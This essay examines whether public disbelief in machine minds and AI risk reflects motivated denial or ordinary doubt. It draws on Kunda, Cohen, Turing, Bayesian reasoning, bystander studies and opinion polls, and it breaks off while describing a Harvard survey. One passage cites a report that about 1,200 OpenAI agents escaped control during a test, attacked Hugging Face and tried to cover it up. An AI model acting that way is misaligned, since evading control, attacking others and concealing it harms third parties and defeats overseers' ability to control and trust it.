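# Motivated denial of feared future technologies, with machine minds as the main case

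## What motivated denial is and how it differs from doubt

Motivated denial is the rejection or avoidance of a claim because it would be painful or damaging if true, rather than because the evidence for it is weak. For example, an investor may check an account every few days while the stock market climbs and stop once it falls, a pattern economists call the ostrich effect. The balance is still easy to check, and it may matter more than before, since a falling market is when the investor might have to make a decision. The investor does not doubt the bank's figures and has a fair idea of which way they have moved, but avoids looking because the news would be unpleasant.

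Some writers think that people treat the prospect of machine minds in much the same way. A machine mind is an artificial system that thinks, or that people believe thinks or feels, in a sense comparable to a human being. Such systems might take over human work, challenge the idea that humans are special or, according to some forecasts, do harm on the scale of civilisation. Writers who see motivated denial in the public's response add that it makes the danger worse, because people do not prepare for what they refuse to consider. Others reply that most people simply doubt the forecasts or feel unable to do anything about them, and some critics regard the term "denial" as a way to dismiss opponents. Judging between these views requires a definition of denial that does not assume any of them is correct.

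### Avoiding evidence and bending it

The investor is engaging in information avoidance, which means choosing not to learn something even when learning it is free and useful. *Information Avoidance* (Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein, 2017), a review of work in economics and psychology, sets two conditions for the active kind. The person must know that the information exists, and must either have free access to it or be willing to avoid it even if access were free. Someone who has never heard of a medical test is therefore not avoiding it, and someone who skips an expensive test may only be saving money. Avoidance is clearest when people pay to stay ignorant. In an experiment by Ganguly and Tasoff that the review describes, 5 per cent of participants gave up $10 rather than learn whether they carried one type of herpes virus, and 16 per cent did so for a second type, which most participants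 thought more serious. Those who paid cannot have been trying to save money, though the great majority did not pay to avoid either result.

People can also weigh evidence in a way that favours a conclusion they want to reach, which is called motivated reasoning. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, the psychologist Ziva Kunda (1990) distinguished accuracy goals, where a person wants the right answer whatever it is, from directional goals, where they want a particular answer. Most researchers now use "motivated reasoning" to mean reasoning with a directional goal. Kunda argued that even people with directional goals cannot believe whatever they like. They search their memory for facts and rules that would support the conclusion they want, and they adopt it only if they can build a case that might persuade a neutral observer. They don't realise that a different goal would have brought different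 facts to mind.

Motivated reasoning can look respectable, and a motive behind a doubt does not make the doubt mistaken. Kunda describes an experiment by Ginossar and Trope that used a well-known puzzle, in which a witness to a hit-and-run accident says that the cab was green. People estimating the chance that the witness is right usually ignore how common green cabs are. Participants who answered as though they were the green cab company's lawyer took it into account, and gave much lower estimates when green cabs were rare. Wanting a particular answer led them to the better statistical rule, though Kunda adds that they may only have searched harder, without bias.

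### Cohen's three forms of denial

In *States of Denial* (2001), the sociologist Stanley Cohen studied how people respond to news of atrocities and sorted denials by what the person denies. Literal denial is the flat statement that the thing is not real or will not happen. For machine minds, it is the claim that no machine will ever think.

Interpretive denial accepts the raw facts but gives them another meaning, as when a government calls what others see as forced expulsion a "transfer of populations". Someone might grant that a program holds a conversation and solves problems that used to need an expert, but call all of it "mere calculation" and so avoid awkward questions.

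A person in implicatory denial accepts the facts and their usual meaning but rejects what they imply for his or her own conduct. For example, a programmer might tell friends that machine minds will probably arrive within twenty years and may well be catastrophic, yet keep planning a career and a pension without taking either possibility into account.

Cohen said that denials can be true and made in good faith. Perhaps no machine will ever think, and "mere calculation" may be the correct description of the program. Even implicatory denial can be reasonable. Cohen's example is that an ordinary person can do nothing about death squads in Colombia. On his account, inaction becomes an evasion when people know what they can and should do, have the means to do it and run no risk. The programmer's pension plan is therefore weak evidence of evasion until somebody names something useful the programmer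 could do instead.

The three forms describe what a person says or does, but not why. Cohen also pointed out that the word "denial" is paradoxical, because we can only call the statement "I didn't know" a denial if we assume that the speaker did know, at least in some sense. He thought this was, strictly speaking, the only legitimate use of the term, and he was most interested in states in which people seem to know and not know at once.

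Denialism is more public than denial, and involves persistently rejecting well-established facts. People often use the word as an accusation, and scholars have not agreed on its meaning. *What Is Denialism?* (2024), a review of 50 publications, found that most of the literature does not distinguish denialism from denial. The review's own definition combines rhetorical tactics (such as citing only the studies that suit one's case), a systematic approach and an underlying motive. In *The Truth About Denial* (2020), the philosopher Adrian Bardon quotes a distinction from the sociologist Keith Kahn-Harris: "Denial is furtive and routine; denialism is combative and extraordinary." The investor who stops logging in is at most in denial, and would become a denialist only by campaigning to convince other people that the market had not fallen.

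### Telling denial from doubt

Suppose four people leave a long report unread that argues machine minds could arrive within ten years and could be catastrophic. A statistician has studied earlier versions of the argument and thinks the trend behind it will not last. A farmer has never come across the idea. A nurse has heard of it but would rather spend the evening on something else. A father of two small children read the first page, felt sick and put the report in a drawer. The statistician has a reasoned doubt, the farmer is ignorant of the subject and the nurse is uninterested. Only the father is in motivated denial, but an observer would see an unread report in all four cases.

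PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI systems, says in *The difficult psychology of existential risk* that most people first respond to the idea of an AI catastrophe with "a mix of ridicule, denial and disbelief". That may well be accurate, but people would also respond to a bad argument with ridicule and disbelief, so the reaction alone does not show that fear produced it.

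The four differ in what would change their response. Better data might change the statistician's mind, and the farmer only needs somebody to mention the subject. The nurse might pick up the report if it dealt with hospitals. The father would read it tonight if he expected it to conclude that his children will be fine. This suggests testing for motivated denial by asking whether the belief or avoidance would change if the consequences changed but the evidence stayed the same. Bardon's definition includes a version of this test. He considers people to be in denial when they have little reason to believe something, have met good reasons to doubt it, and would stop believing it without some emotional need.

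Kunda had run an experiment of this kind in 1987. Men and women read an article claiming that caffeine was risky for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine, and so had more to lose if the article was true, found it less convincing than women who consumed little. This gap appeared only when the article described the health risk as serious. Men showed no such gap, though they presumably held the same background beliefs about caffeine.

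In a later study by Sherman and Kunda, some readers were told that caffeine made a disease worse and others that it held the disease back. Heavy consumers were harder to persuade of the first claim, and light consumers were harder to persuade of the second, so it is unlikely that heavy consumers are just more sceptical people. The bias had limits. Threatened readers rated the strong parts of the study's method as less strong than other readers did, but they could still tell them from the weaker parts.

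Raising the stakes can make people more accurate. To motivate people to be accurate, researchers make a wrong judgement matter more without making any one answer more attractive. A reader who checks a claim about human extinction more closely than a claim about next week's weather may therefore only be behaving sensibly. Evidence of denial would be doubt that grows as the conclusion becomes more unwelcome, by more than any increase in its importance would explain.

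People also resist messages for reasons other than fear of their content. Fransen, Smit and Verlegh (2015), in *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion*, list three motives for resistance: a sense that the message threatens one's freedom, reluctance to change, and worry about deception. Someone who discounts an AI company's warning about its own product because they suspect it is a kind of advertising is worried about deception. That suspicion would remain even if the predicted consequences were mild, so the test correctly leaves this person out.

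People's wishes usually agree with their existing beliefs, which makes motivated denial hard to identify. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) explains that a person may reject unwelcome evidence because it is unwelcome or because it conflicts with what they already thought, and that the two explanations often predict the same behaviour. It describes a 2024 study in which Celniker and Ditto tried to separate them. Participants reported whether they thought a policy worked and, separately, whether they supported it. They then judged the methods of an invented study, some of them without knowing its results. Both belief and desire contributed to the bias, although the beliefs may themselves have grown out of earlier desires.

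Researchers also disagree about how much bias is too much. Some think a person with well-founded convictions is right to expect flaws in evidence that contradicts them, while others think a study's quality doesn't depend on whether one likes the result. Hutmacher and colleagues regard this as a normative question that experiments cannot settle. It matters for machine minds because a computer scientist who has watched several confident predictions fail has some justification for doubting the next one, and to other people that doubt will look like denial.

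Because an experiment compares groups, it can show that unwelcome consequences lowered belief on average, but not that a particular doubter would have believed the claim if it had been more pleasant.

### Why future technologies are a hard case

The familiar examples of denial concern things that have already happened, such as a diagnosis, a massacre, or a measured rise in temperature. With a future technology, there are only forecasts of varying quality and no settled fact to deny. Bardon reserves "denial" for beliefs that survive strong contrary evidence, and he speaks of wishful thinking where the evidence does not settle the question. By that standard, much comfortable disbelief about machine minds would be wishful thinking even if fear were its only cause. Defining motivated denial by its cause covers both cases, but then we can't assume that a person in denial is wrong.

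Some suspicion of AI forecasts is warranted. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, observes that AI researchers have made bold predictions since the field began, and blames both vague theoretical assumptions and opportunism. If so, wishes can inflate belief in machine minds as easily as fear can suppress it. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, nevertheless draws parallels between doubt about AI risks and other kinds of scientific scepticism, and lists "AI Risk Denialism" as a keyword. The parallel seems weak on the most important point, because a person who rejects climate science has to explain away measurements, whereas a forecast of catastrophe concerns events that have not happened.

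Unlike forecasts, claims about present systems can often be checked now. In Mind Matters' *Heavens! Are You an AI Denialist?*, Richard Stevens, a lawyer and critic of the label "AI denialist", gives examples of real denialism, such as the claim that large language models (the programs behind chatbots) are fake and nobody uses them. As machines improve, more forecasts become facts, and rejecting them comes closer to denial in Bardon's strict sense.

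People may also refuse a scenario for reasons other than fear. Farmer and Bouthillier (2025), in *Denial as an ethical problem*, report on two forums of 30 citizens each, which discussed who should get intensive care in a pandemic once the beds ran out. On the first day participants kept proposing ways to find more beds, though the organisers had told them that there were none. On the second day the organisers told the story of a patient arriving at a full hospital, and the discussion became productive. Farmer and Bouthillier interpret the first day as denial. They may be right, but one participant's statement, "My opinion is that we should not choose", could equally be a moral position, and the new story changed how the problem was presented but not its consequences. Someone who answers a question about catastrophic machine minds with "then we shouldn't build them" is in a similar position,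 because when a technology does not yet exist, that answer responds to the forecast rather than evading it.

It also matters which forecast a person rejects. That machine minds are possible, that they are near and that they are dangerous are three separate claims, and each rests on its own evidence. The objection that Alan Turing described in 1950, that thinking machines would be too dreadful to believe in, concerns possibility. An engineer might accept that machine minds are possible and dangerous but think they are a century away. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, who work on AI themselves, dispute a danger. They argue that a focus on human extinction in the distant future may distract from the harm AI could do to society today. People hiding from bad news would be unlikely to reject one danger while warning of another. In *Examining popular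 arguments against AI existential risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) analyze objections to the extinction forecast philosophically, which is the ordinary way to treat a doubt that comes with reasons.

A frightened person needs to reject only one of the three claims to feel safe. If machines cannot think, the date does not matter, and if they are harmless, an early date may be welcome. The person could therefore reject whichever claim has the weakest support at the time, then switch to another when the evidence for it improves. Someone who said ten years ago that machine minds were impossible, and now says they will be harmless, may have been doing this. Or the person may have learned something about whether machine minds are possible and kept an independent opinion on whether they are dangerous.

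To find out, one has to apply the test to each claim separately. The claim that machine minds are near is fairly simple to test. An experimenter can give two groups the same evidence about progress, tell one group that machine minds would be harmless and the other that they would be catastrophic, and see whether the second group predicts a later date. The claim that machine minds are dangerous is harder to test, because the danger is itself the consequence, so making it milder changes the claim. In the caffeine study, Kunda kept the claimed danger the same and compared the people it threatened with those it did not, which suggests a way around this problem.

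## The case that fear makes people disbelieve

The idea that people disbelieve in thinking machines because they dread them is older than the term "artificial intelligence". In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing proposed a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to work out which is which. He predicted that in about fifty years a computer would play so well that the average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of being right after five minutes. He then answered a series of objections, the second of which he called "Heads in the Sand".

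The objection is that "the consequences of machines thinking would be too dreadful", so we should hope and believe that they cannot think. Turing said that people seldom put it so openly, but that it "affects most of us who think about it at all". He thought people like to believe that humans are superior to the rest of creation, and would most like this superiority to be necessary, because then humans could not lose it. He expected the feeling to be strong among intellectuals, who value the power of thinking more than other people do and are more inclined to base human superiority on it. He also thought it helped to explain the popularity of the theological argument that only beings with immortal souls can think.

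Turing thought the "Heads in the Sand" objection was too insubstantial to need refuting. He said consolation would be more appropriate, and joked that people might look for it in the transmigration of souls. The objection gives a reason to wish that machines could not think but no reason to believe that they cannot, so it contains no claim about machines to dispute. Turing thought that people who made the mathematical objection would mostly accept his imitation game as a basis for discussion, but that those who held the theological or "Heads in the Sand" objections "would probably not be interested in any criteria".

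Turing did not blame fear for all disbelief. Many people told him that a machine could never be kind, fall in love or do something really new, and he put this down mostly to experience. In his account, people see thousands of machines, all ugly and each useful only for its own purpose, and naturally conclude that machines must be like that. He thought this conclusion was mistaken, but it does not come from fear. He gave no evidence of how common each kind of disbelief was, so his "most of us" is one well-placed observer's impression.

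K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, made a similar charge in *Engines of Creation* (1986). He wrote that people had called AI impossible when they could not see how to achieve it "or would be upset if they could". An explanation might change the minds of the first group, but the second would resist it. Drexler also worried about "comforting doubts" because he thought people who dismissed AI would not prepare for it.

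He also complained that people keep changing the definition of intelligence: when a machine does something that was thought to require intelligence, they decide that the task never required any. This does happen, but fear need not be the cause. In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by calculating enormous numbers of positions. Anyone who had believed that only a thinking being could play so well then had to accept that Deep Blue could think or decide that chess requires less thought than they had supposed. Someone with no fear of machines could easily have reached the second conclusion.

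### Denial as a stage of grief

Louis Rosenberg, a computer scientist who runs an AI company, made this argument in two essays in late 2025. In VentureBeat, he wrote that the public was in a "collective state of AI denial" because humans might soon lose "cognitive supremacy". He described how opinion had turned against AI after OpenAI released GPT-5 that summer to mixed reviews. Commentators were saying that progress had slowed, that the industry was a bubble and that its products were "slop". Rosenberg called the talk of a bubble a "societal defense mechanism" and cited evidence against the pessimism. Google's new model, Gemini 3, was a large improvement, and 85 per cent of organisations in a Deloitte survey had increased their spending on AI that year.

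The spending figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because companies also spend heavily during bubbles. A technology can be both overpriced and important, as the internet was in 2000, so a person who calls AI a bubble may agree with Rosenberg about everything AI can do. His argument is stronger when he describes people who insist that creativity and emotional intelligence will always be beyond machines. If people need to feel superior, as Turing thought, we would expect them to defend whichever abilities machines have not yet matched. Rosenberg expects these people to be wrong about both abilities. He thinks machines will soon read human emotions better than people do, and that companies could use this to manipulate people.

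In his other essay, *The rise of AI denialism*, Rosenberg wrote that society was entering "the first stage of grief". The linguist Emily Bender replied in the newsletter Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 that AI's opponents are actively fighting it. The psychiatrist Elisabeth Kübler-Ross listed the stages as denial, anger, bargaining, depression and acceptance in *On Death and Dying* (1969). She based them on interviews with dying patients, and others later applied them to bereavement. Research on bereaved people has given the sequence little support. Mourners differ widely, many never go through some of the stages, and disbelief is often not their strongest early reaction.

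Grief is therefore a metaphor here, and the public's denial is no reason to expect anger and bargaining to follow. The metaphor also assumes that the loss Rosenberg forecasts will happen, which is the point in dispute. A widow who cannot believe that her husband is dead has already lost him, but people who think Rosenberg's forecast is wrong have no reason to grieve.

In *The Five Stages Of AI Grief* (2024), Benjamin Bratton, a professor at the University of California, San Diego, uses the same five stages more cautiously. He says that his stages come in no particular order and are "mere typology", not a psychological diagnosis. He starts from Sigmund Freud's idea that some discoveries are traumatic because they remove humans from a privileged place. Copernicus moved the Earth from the centre of the universe, Darwin put humans among the animals, and Freud believed that psychoanalysis was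 a third such trauma. Bratton thinks AI is becoming another, because it suggests that intelligence is not unique to humans and is not what it feels like from the inside.

Bratton finds several motives for denial besides fear. Some people say that AI cannot be intelligent because it has no body, which he thinks judges a machine by how it differs from a human. Others oppose the corporations that make AI by saying it is not real. Still others staked their reputations on the failure of deep learning, the method behind current systems, and would be embarrassed to have been wrong. He also credits denial with helping the field, which he thinks moved from hand-written logical rules to deep learning because critics kept refuting researchers' claims for the older approach.

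His scheme counts almost any opinion about AI as a form of grief. In this scheme, people who want to regulate AI are bargaining, and people who expect it to cause human extinction are depressed. Even acceptance can be a way of escaping guilt, by treating whatever happens as inevitable. It is a lively way to sort opinions, but it is too broad to help us tell who is frightened.

### Capability, importance and danger

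The writers who complain of denial disagree about what people are denying. The political scientist Yascha Mounk thinks it is mainly what AI can do and how much it will matter. In *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists* (2025), he describes three kinds of denialist article. The first says that AI is incompetent, which Mounk considers the purest denialism because anyone who tries a chatbot can see that the claim is wrong. The second says that AI is a "stochastic parrot", a program that strings words together by probability without understanding them. Mounk accepts that the programs predict the next word, but says that this does not reduce the effect of a machine that finishes weeks of skilled work in an instant. The third says that AI will have little economic impact. He replies that firms and professions take a long time to reorganise around a new technology, particularly one that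 threatens well-connected people's salaries.

People who call AI incompetent against plain evidence are in denial even by Bardon's strict standard. But the claim about AI's economic effects is still a prediction, and Mounk concedes that the productivity gains had not appeared when he wrote. He also quotes the *New Yorker* writer Jia Tolentino, who called AI "gross" and said that she had never used ChatGPT. Chatbots are free to try, so her avoidance resembles that of the investor who will not look at an account balance. But people also avoid things they consider harmful, and Tolentino's reasons included bias and loneliness.

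Mounk includes himself in the problem. He is convinced that AI is, if anything, "underhyped", yet finds it hard to act on that belief. This sounds like what Cohen calls implicatory denial, but Mounk explains it by saying that he is not a programmer, struggles to find the right people to talk to and gets few readers when his magazine covers the subject. These reasons describe someone who does not know what to do, and none of them involves fear.

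Other writers argue that people deny the danger of AI. Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, describes a summer of incidents in which AI systems broke into other companies' computers. In the largest, about 1,200 OpenAI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) escaped the company's control during a test, attacked the technology company Hugging Face and tried to cover up what they had done. Anyone who still says that AI systems never escape control is rejecting a fact. The incidents also make the forecast of extinction harder to dismiss.

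Who counts as a denier depends on whether the thing being denied is the machines' capability or their danger. Suppose the head of an AI company expects machines to surpass humans within a few years and to bring nothing but prosperity. Futrelle would object seriously to this view, but Mounk would not. The computer scientist Blaise Agüera y Arcas is a real example of someone the two would judge differently. According to Bratton, he invented a mocking name for the way one sceptic keeps revising his objections to deep learning. He is also among the AI researchers who called the risk of extinction an illusion.

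In *An Inconvenient Truth About AI* (2026), the historian Rutger Bregman compares the political left's response to AI with the right's response to climate change. To show how far the doubters have fallen behind, he cites measurements by the research group METR of the longest coding task that AI can complete. In 2022 it was a task that would take a skilled person about 30 seconds, and by early 2026 it was one that would take 12 hours. He also describes the risks of biological attacks and extreme concentrations of power. Bregman opposes a moratorium on AI, and says that shouting "no" in the hope that the future will go away is the left's own version of climate denial. PauseAI, which wants a halt, sees denial in people who ignore the dangers it believes justify one.

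PauseAI gives the most detailed of these accounts of why people dismiss extinction. It says the idea conflicts with beliefs people rely on, such as that sensible people are in charge and that their children will grow old. People therefore look for another explanation of the warnings, and can conclude either that AI companies are exaggerating to raise money or that the people giving the warnings belong to a cult. PauseAI thinks these explanations are compelling mainly because they are comforting. But it also lists as causes that every past prediction of the end of the world has been wrong and that most new technologies have turned out well. These are ordinary grounds for doubt, like the experience of machines that Turing described, whether or not they are good enough.

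The strongest testimony for this view comes from Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who took years to accept warnings about its dangers. In an interview quoted by PauseAI, he says it is hard on the ego to accept that decades of one's work might be very dangerous, and adds, "I think that I didn't want to think too much about it". This is a first-hand report of avoidance from someone with the knowledge to assess the arguments. However, he was recalling his motives after changing his mind, and he could only guess that other researchers had felt the same.

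### The argument in steps

None of these writers sets the argument out formally. A version that relies on as little as possible would be:

1. Many people reject or avoid the claim that machine minds are possible, near, important or dangerous. (Empirical)
2. If the claim were true, it would cost those people something they value, such as their work, their status or their safety. (Empirical)
3. When a conclusion would cost people something, they tend to demand more evidence for it or to avoid the subject. (Empirical)
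4. This tendency causes a substantial part of the rejection described in the first premise, beyond what ignorance, distrust and ordinary reasons for doubt would produce. (Empirical)
5. Therefore, a substantial part of that rejection is motivated denial. (Follows from the definition)

Fear could make people reject the claim whether or not it is true. Rosenberg, Mounk and PauseAI all add that it is true, which they need to say that the doubters are mistaken as well as biased. That is only partly an empirical question, because it takes judgement to decide how much a trend in test results should count as evidence of a future catastrophe, and well-informed people judge this differently.

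The first three premises are fairly safe. Surveys can establish how many people reject which claim, the possible losses are real, and Kunda's caffeine experiments are an example of the tendency described in the third. The argument depends mainly on the fourth, which is a claim about causes. These writers support it with anecdotes, Bengio's testimony and the fact that people still doubt claims for which the writers think the evidence is good.

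The argument can also become impossible to disprove. A writer posting as A. Nobody on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, published an essay predicting that AI would cause human extinction, and it received a muted response. The writer claimed that friends who made jokes or said only "Yeah, I read it" were overwhelmed, and that AI researchers who disagreed would be protecting their egos. Anyone who questioned the writer's credentials would be using "a psychological defense mechanism", although nobody had yet done so. Every response short of agreement would count as confirmation, so none of them is evidence for the theory. The theory is worth testing only if it predicts something that ordinary doubt would not explain.

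### What the view predicts

People should disbelieve a claim more when they personally have more to lose if it is true. A translator loses most if machines are capable, while an AI researcher like Bengio loses most, at least in pride, if they are dangerous. Translators should therefore be more inclined than AI researchers to doubt that machines are capable, and less inclined to doubt that they are dangerous. As with Sherman and Kunda's caffeine drinkers, general scepticism could not easily explain both differences.

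In *why smart people make weak arguments* (2026), Kumar, Themelis and colleagues at Boston University argue that academics, writers and artists accept poor arguments against AI because it threatens their income and status, much as Turing would have expected. They quote the psychologist Paul Bloom, who compares asking academics about ChatGPT to asking taxi drivers about Uber. They also say that a motive does not refute an argument, and that these critics are experts on the institutions AI may damage. The prediction is difficult to test because the people with the most to lose often know the most. A translator who says that machine translation is poor may be afraid for his job, or may have noticed mistakes that other people miss.

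Kumar and colleagues' main example is the environmental harm from using chatbots, which they argue critics greatly exaggerate. By their figures, a year of heavy use produces about 11 kilograms of carbon dioxide, while the average American's total footprint is 14 tonnes a year. If they are right about the motive, a threat to people's livelihoods has made them believe in a harm too easily. Fear of AI could therefore lower belief in its usefulness while raising belief in some of its dangers, and a survey that measured only whether people "believe in AI" would miss both effects.

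If fear causes disbelief, objections should also shift. Bratton describes a cycle in which a critic calls something impossible, sees it happen, says it doesn't count, predicts it will soon fail and finally calls it bad for society. Bregman gives a similar sequence, from "autocomplete" to "it will never reason" to "it's a bubble". But his sequence describes a crowd, and the people who called AI a parrot in 2021 may not be the ones who called it a bubble four years later. Even when the same person raises a new objection, it may be honest.

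Measuring that person's confidence would be more telling. A man might be 90 per cent sure that machines will never think, mainly because he thinks they cannot do original mathematics. When a machine does some, he should become less sure. If he finds another reason and stays at 90 per cent, and does the same after the next surprise, his belief probably did not depend on those reasons.

If fear makes people disbelieve, a frightened person should welcome an argument that machine minds are impossible or harmless, and should stop asking questions once they have one. Accepting a comforting argument that is no better than a frightening one they rejected would be evidence of this. Relief alone proves little, because anybody would be glad to hear that a catastrophe is not coming. PauseAI's claim about the "hype" and "cult" explanations could be tested by giving people equally weak evidence that the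 warnings are sincere and that they are a sales technique, and comparing how readily they accept each.

Turing's remark about consolation suggests another test, which is to reduce people's dread without giving them new evidence about machines. If a novelist doubts out of fear that a machine could write a good novel, promising her a secure income whatever happens should make her less doubtful. The promise should not change her doubt if it comes from the machine-written novels she has read.

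## The case that ordinary doubt and powerlessness explain the response

People can disbelieve a frightening forecast without wishing it to be false, or believe it and do nothing because they see nothing useful to do. If these two explanations account for most of what Rosenberg, Mounk and PauseAI describe, then fear explains little of it, and the fourth premise of the argument from fear fails.

### How far a warning should move someone

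Bayes' theorem is the rule in probability for how much evidence should change a belief. It starts from a prior, the probability someone gives a claim before seeing the evidence. It then compares how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false.

Suppose experts issue public warnings about 90 per cent of the radical forecasts that are true and 30 per cent of those that are false. A woman who has heard many such forecasts thinks that only 1 in 100 is true. Out of 1,000 forecasts, she would expect 10 true ones, 9 of them with warnings, and 990 false ones, 297 of them with warnings. That makes 306 warnings, of which 9 are right, so hearing a warning should raise her belief from 1 per cent to about 3 per cent. Her brother thinks that 1 forecast in 10 is true. He would expect warnings about 90 true forecasts and 270 false ones, so the same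 warning should take him to 25 per cent. In general, someone with a prior of *p* should end at:

0.9*p* / (0.9*p* + 0.3(1 − *p*))

The brother and sister agree about how reliable warnings are, and both have changed their minds by the right amount, so neither is in denial. But the brother now thinks the forecast is about eight times as likely as his sister does, and he could easily suspect her of not wanting to know.

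More warnings should bring their estimates closer together if the warnings are independent. Each one triples the odds, so five would take the sister from 1 per cent to about 71 per cent. But many people who warn about AI know each other, read the same papers and work for the same few companies. If the second expert is only repeating the first, the sister learns almost nothing from the second warning. Distrust also weakens a warning's effect. If the brother believes that AI companies like to make their products sound dangerous, and would issue warnings about 80 per cent of false forecasts, a warning should move him only from 10 per cent to 11.

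The calculation shows that a low belief can be reasonable, but not that a particular person's is. Bayes' theorem does not determine the sister's prior, and she may have settled on 1 per cent because 10 per cent was too frightening. One check would be to ask her about a welcome forecast with a similar history, such as a cure for ageing. If she gives it 10 per cent and can't say what makes it more likely, her wishes are probably affecting her priors.

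Doubt also explains indifference less well than it explains disbelief. Few people would board an aeroplane that had a 3 per cent chance of crashing, so even the sister has a reason to want precautions against a catastrophe.

### The record of past forecasts

In 1986 Drexler worried that comforting doubts would stop people from preparing, but his later predictions gave them some grounds for doubt. In 1995 he and six other futurists made predictions for the next thirty years or so. Drexler expected machines that could build things molecule by molecule, the revival of frozen bodies and human minds running on computers. None of this has happened in that time, and a later comparison ranked him last of the seven. He had been right in 1986 that a worldwide hypertext system was less than a decade away. His admirers read him more for what may be possible than for dates, but someone deciding whether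 to prepare now needs the dates.

Forecasters have also been too cautious. *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2017 essay by the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, gives two examples of people who misjudged their own inventions. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. More recently, AI became good enough to win the International Mathematical Olympiad more than a decade before forecasters had expected in 2021, as Kestin and Soares note in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Anyone who thought rapid progress unlikely because earlier forecasts had failed should by now consider it more likely.

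Every past prediction of the end of the world has been wrong, as PauseAI grants, but this is less reassuring than many people think, because nobody would have survived to record a correct one. The record does show that people often make such predictions on poor grounds, which is a reason to examine the grounds closely this time.

### The smoke-filled room

People also judge danger by watching each other. In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill in a questionnaire, then fed smoke into the room through a vent. Of the students who sat alone, 75 per cent reported the smoke. When three students sat together, somebody reported it in only three of eight groups, although it grew thick enough to make them cough. If each student had decided independently and been as likely to report it as a student alone, somebody would have done so in about 98 per cent of groups.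 Of the students who sat with two actors who ignored the smoke, 10 per cent reported it.

A common explanation is pluralistic ignorance, in which each member of a group hides a private worry and assumes from the others' calm that they aren't worried. In a group of three students, for example, each tries to look calm while glancing at the other two. Each then treats the others' behaviour as two independent opinions that nothing is wrong, when it is partly a response to his own.

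Students who were alone were much more likely to act than students in company, though the two groups saw the same smoke and a fire would have been equally deadly to both. Motivated denial, in this case a wish for the smoke to be harmless, therefore cannot explain the difference.

Yudkowsky thinks that pluralistic ignorance also holds people back from acting on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do almost any intellectual work a human can. He points out that a ringing fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door, yet people leave the building when they hear the alarm and hesitate when they see the smoke. He thinks this is because the alarm creates common knowledge. Everyone knows there may be a fire and knows that everyone else knows it, so nobody looks foolish by leaving. He argues that no event will do the same for AGI, because people will always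 be able to dispute what the latest advance means. When the program AlphaGo beat the best human players of the board game Go, for example, anyone could say that Go had turned out to be easier than expected.

He also doubts that confident sceptics have worked out their reasons. At one conference, most of a panel of famous researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. Yudkowsky asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two answered hesitantly. One predicted that programs, which then scored 50 to 60 per cent on a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, would not reach 80 or 90 per cent. A result of about 70 per cent appeared within months. Yudkowsky concluded that the panel had been saying what sounded respectable and had not thought about the field's future until he asked. The panellists may have fallen silent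 only because short-range predictions are embarrassing to get wrong, although that would support his point about embarrassment.

Katja Grace (2021), who studies AI forecasting, disagrees with him about fire alarms. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, this time with an alarm ringing too, people with unconcerned companions still stayed in their seats. In another demonstration, people who heard an alarm waited for someone to tell them what to do. Grace accepts that embarrassment makes people slower to act on risks, but she does not think it stops them from acting until a signal comes. In her view, evidence builds up, discussion spreads, and a few people speak early despite the embarrassment, which makes it easier for others to follow. If she is right, the public should eventually respond to AI, though late and gradually.

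She also notes that Latané and Darley preferred a slightly different explanation, in which people with relaxed companions fail to see the smoke as dangerous at all. The students who stayed reportedly said they had thought it was probably not smoke. If that was true, they had made the ordinary mistake of trusting people who knew no more than they did, and were not concealing a fear.

Groups do not always hold people back. The podcast Skeptoid describes a later study of video recordings of real public conflicts in three places with different levels of crime. At least one bystander intervened about 90 per cent of the time, and intervention was most likely when the most people were present. But a fight is easy to recognise, whereas smoke from a vent might be steam, and the danger from AI has been similarly hard for people outside the field to recognise.

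### What people tell pollsters

About half of American adults say in surveys that AI is dangerous, and few would say so if dread stopped most people from believing it. In a Yahoo/YouGov (2025) survey of 1,770 American adults in late October 2025, 53 per cent thought it likely that AI would destroy humanity "at some point in the future", including 20 per cent who thought it very likely. In the same month the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults, of whom 48.6 per cent considered AI very or extremely risky for society and 34.7 per cent considered it that risky for the average American.

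The share of people who report concern about extinction depends heavily on the question. In an early YouGov poll of 20,810 adults, 46 per cent were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. A follow-up poll found that at least four other possible causes of extinction worried more people. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* found only 41 per cent concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. The 46 and 41 per cent figures come from different times, but AI is a technology, so the broader question should, if anything, have produced the higher figure. In the technology survey, 84 per cent were concerned about technology's effect on misinformation, so extinction was far from the most common worry.

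Political differences are harder to explain by fear. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found that the share of liberals concerned about this rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 per cent. Extinction would kill both groups, so dread of it can't easily explain why concern rose only among liberals. The two groups may trust different people. Party loyalty can also bias reasoning, but that is a different motive from fear of machines.

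### An audience at Harvard

Polls can't show how people respond to the argument itself. A survey at Harvard University on 11 March 2026 came closer, because the same people answered before and after hearing it. The event began with a 13-minute talk by Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author with Yudkowsky of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and then the audience asked questions. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys.

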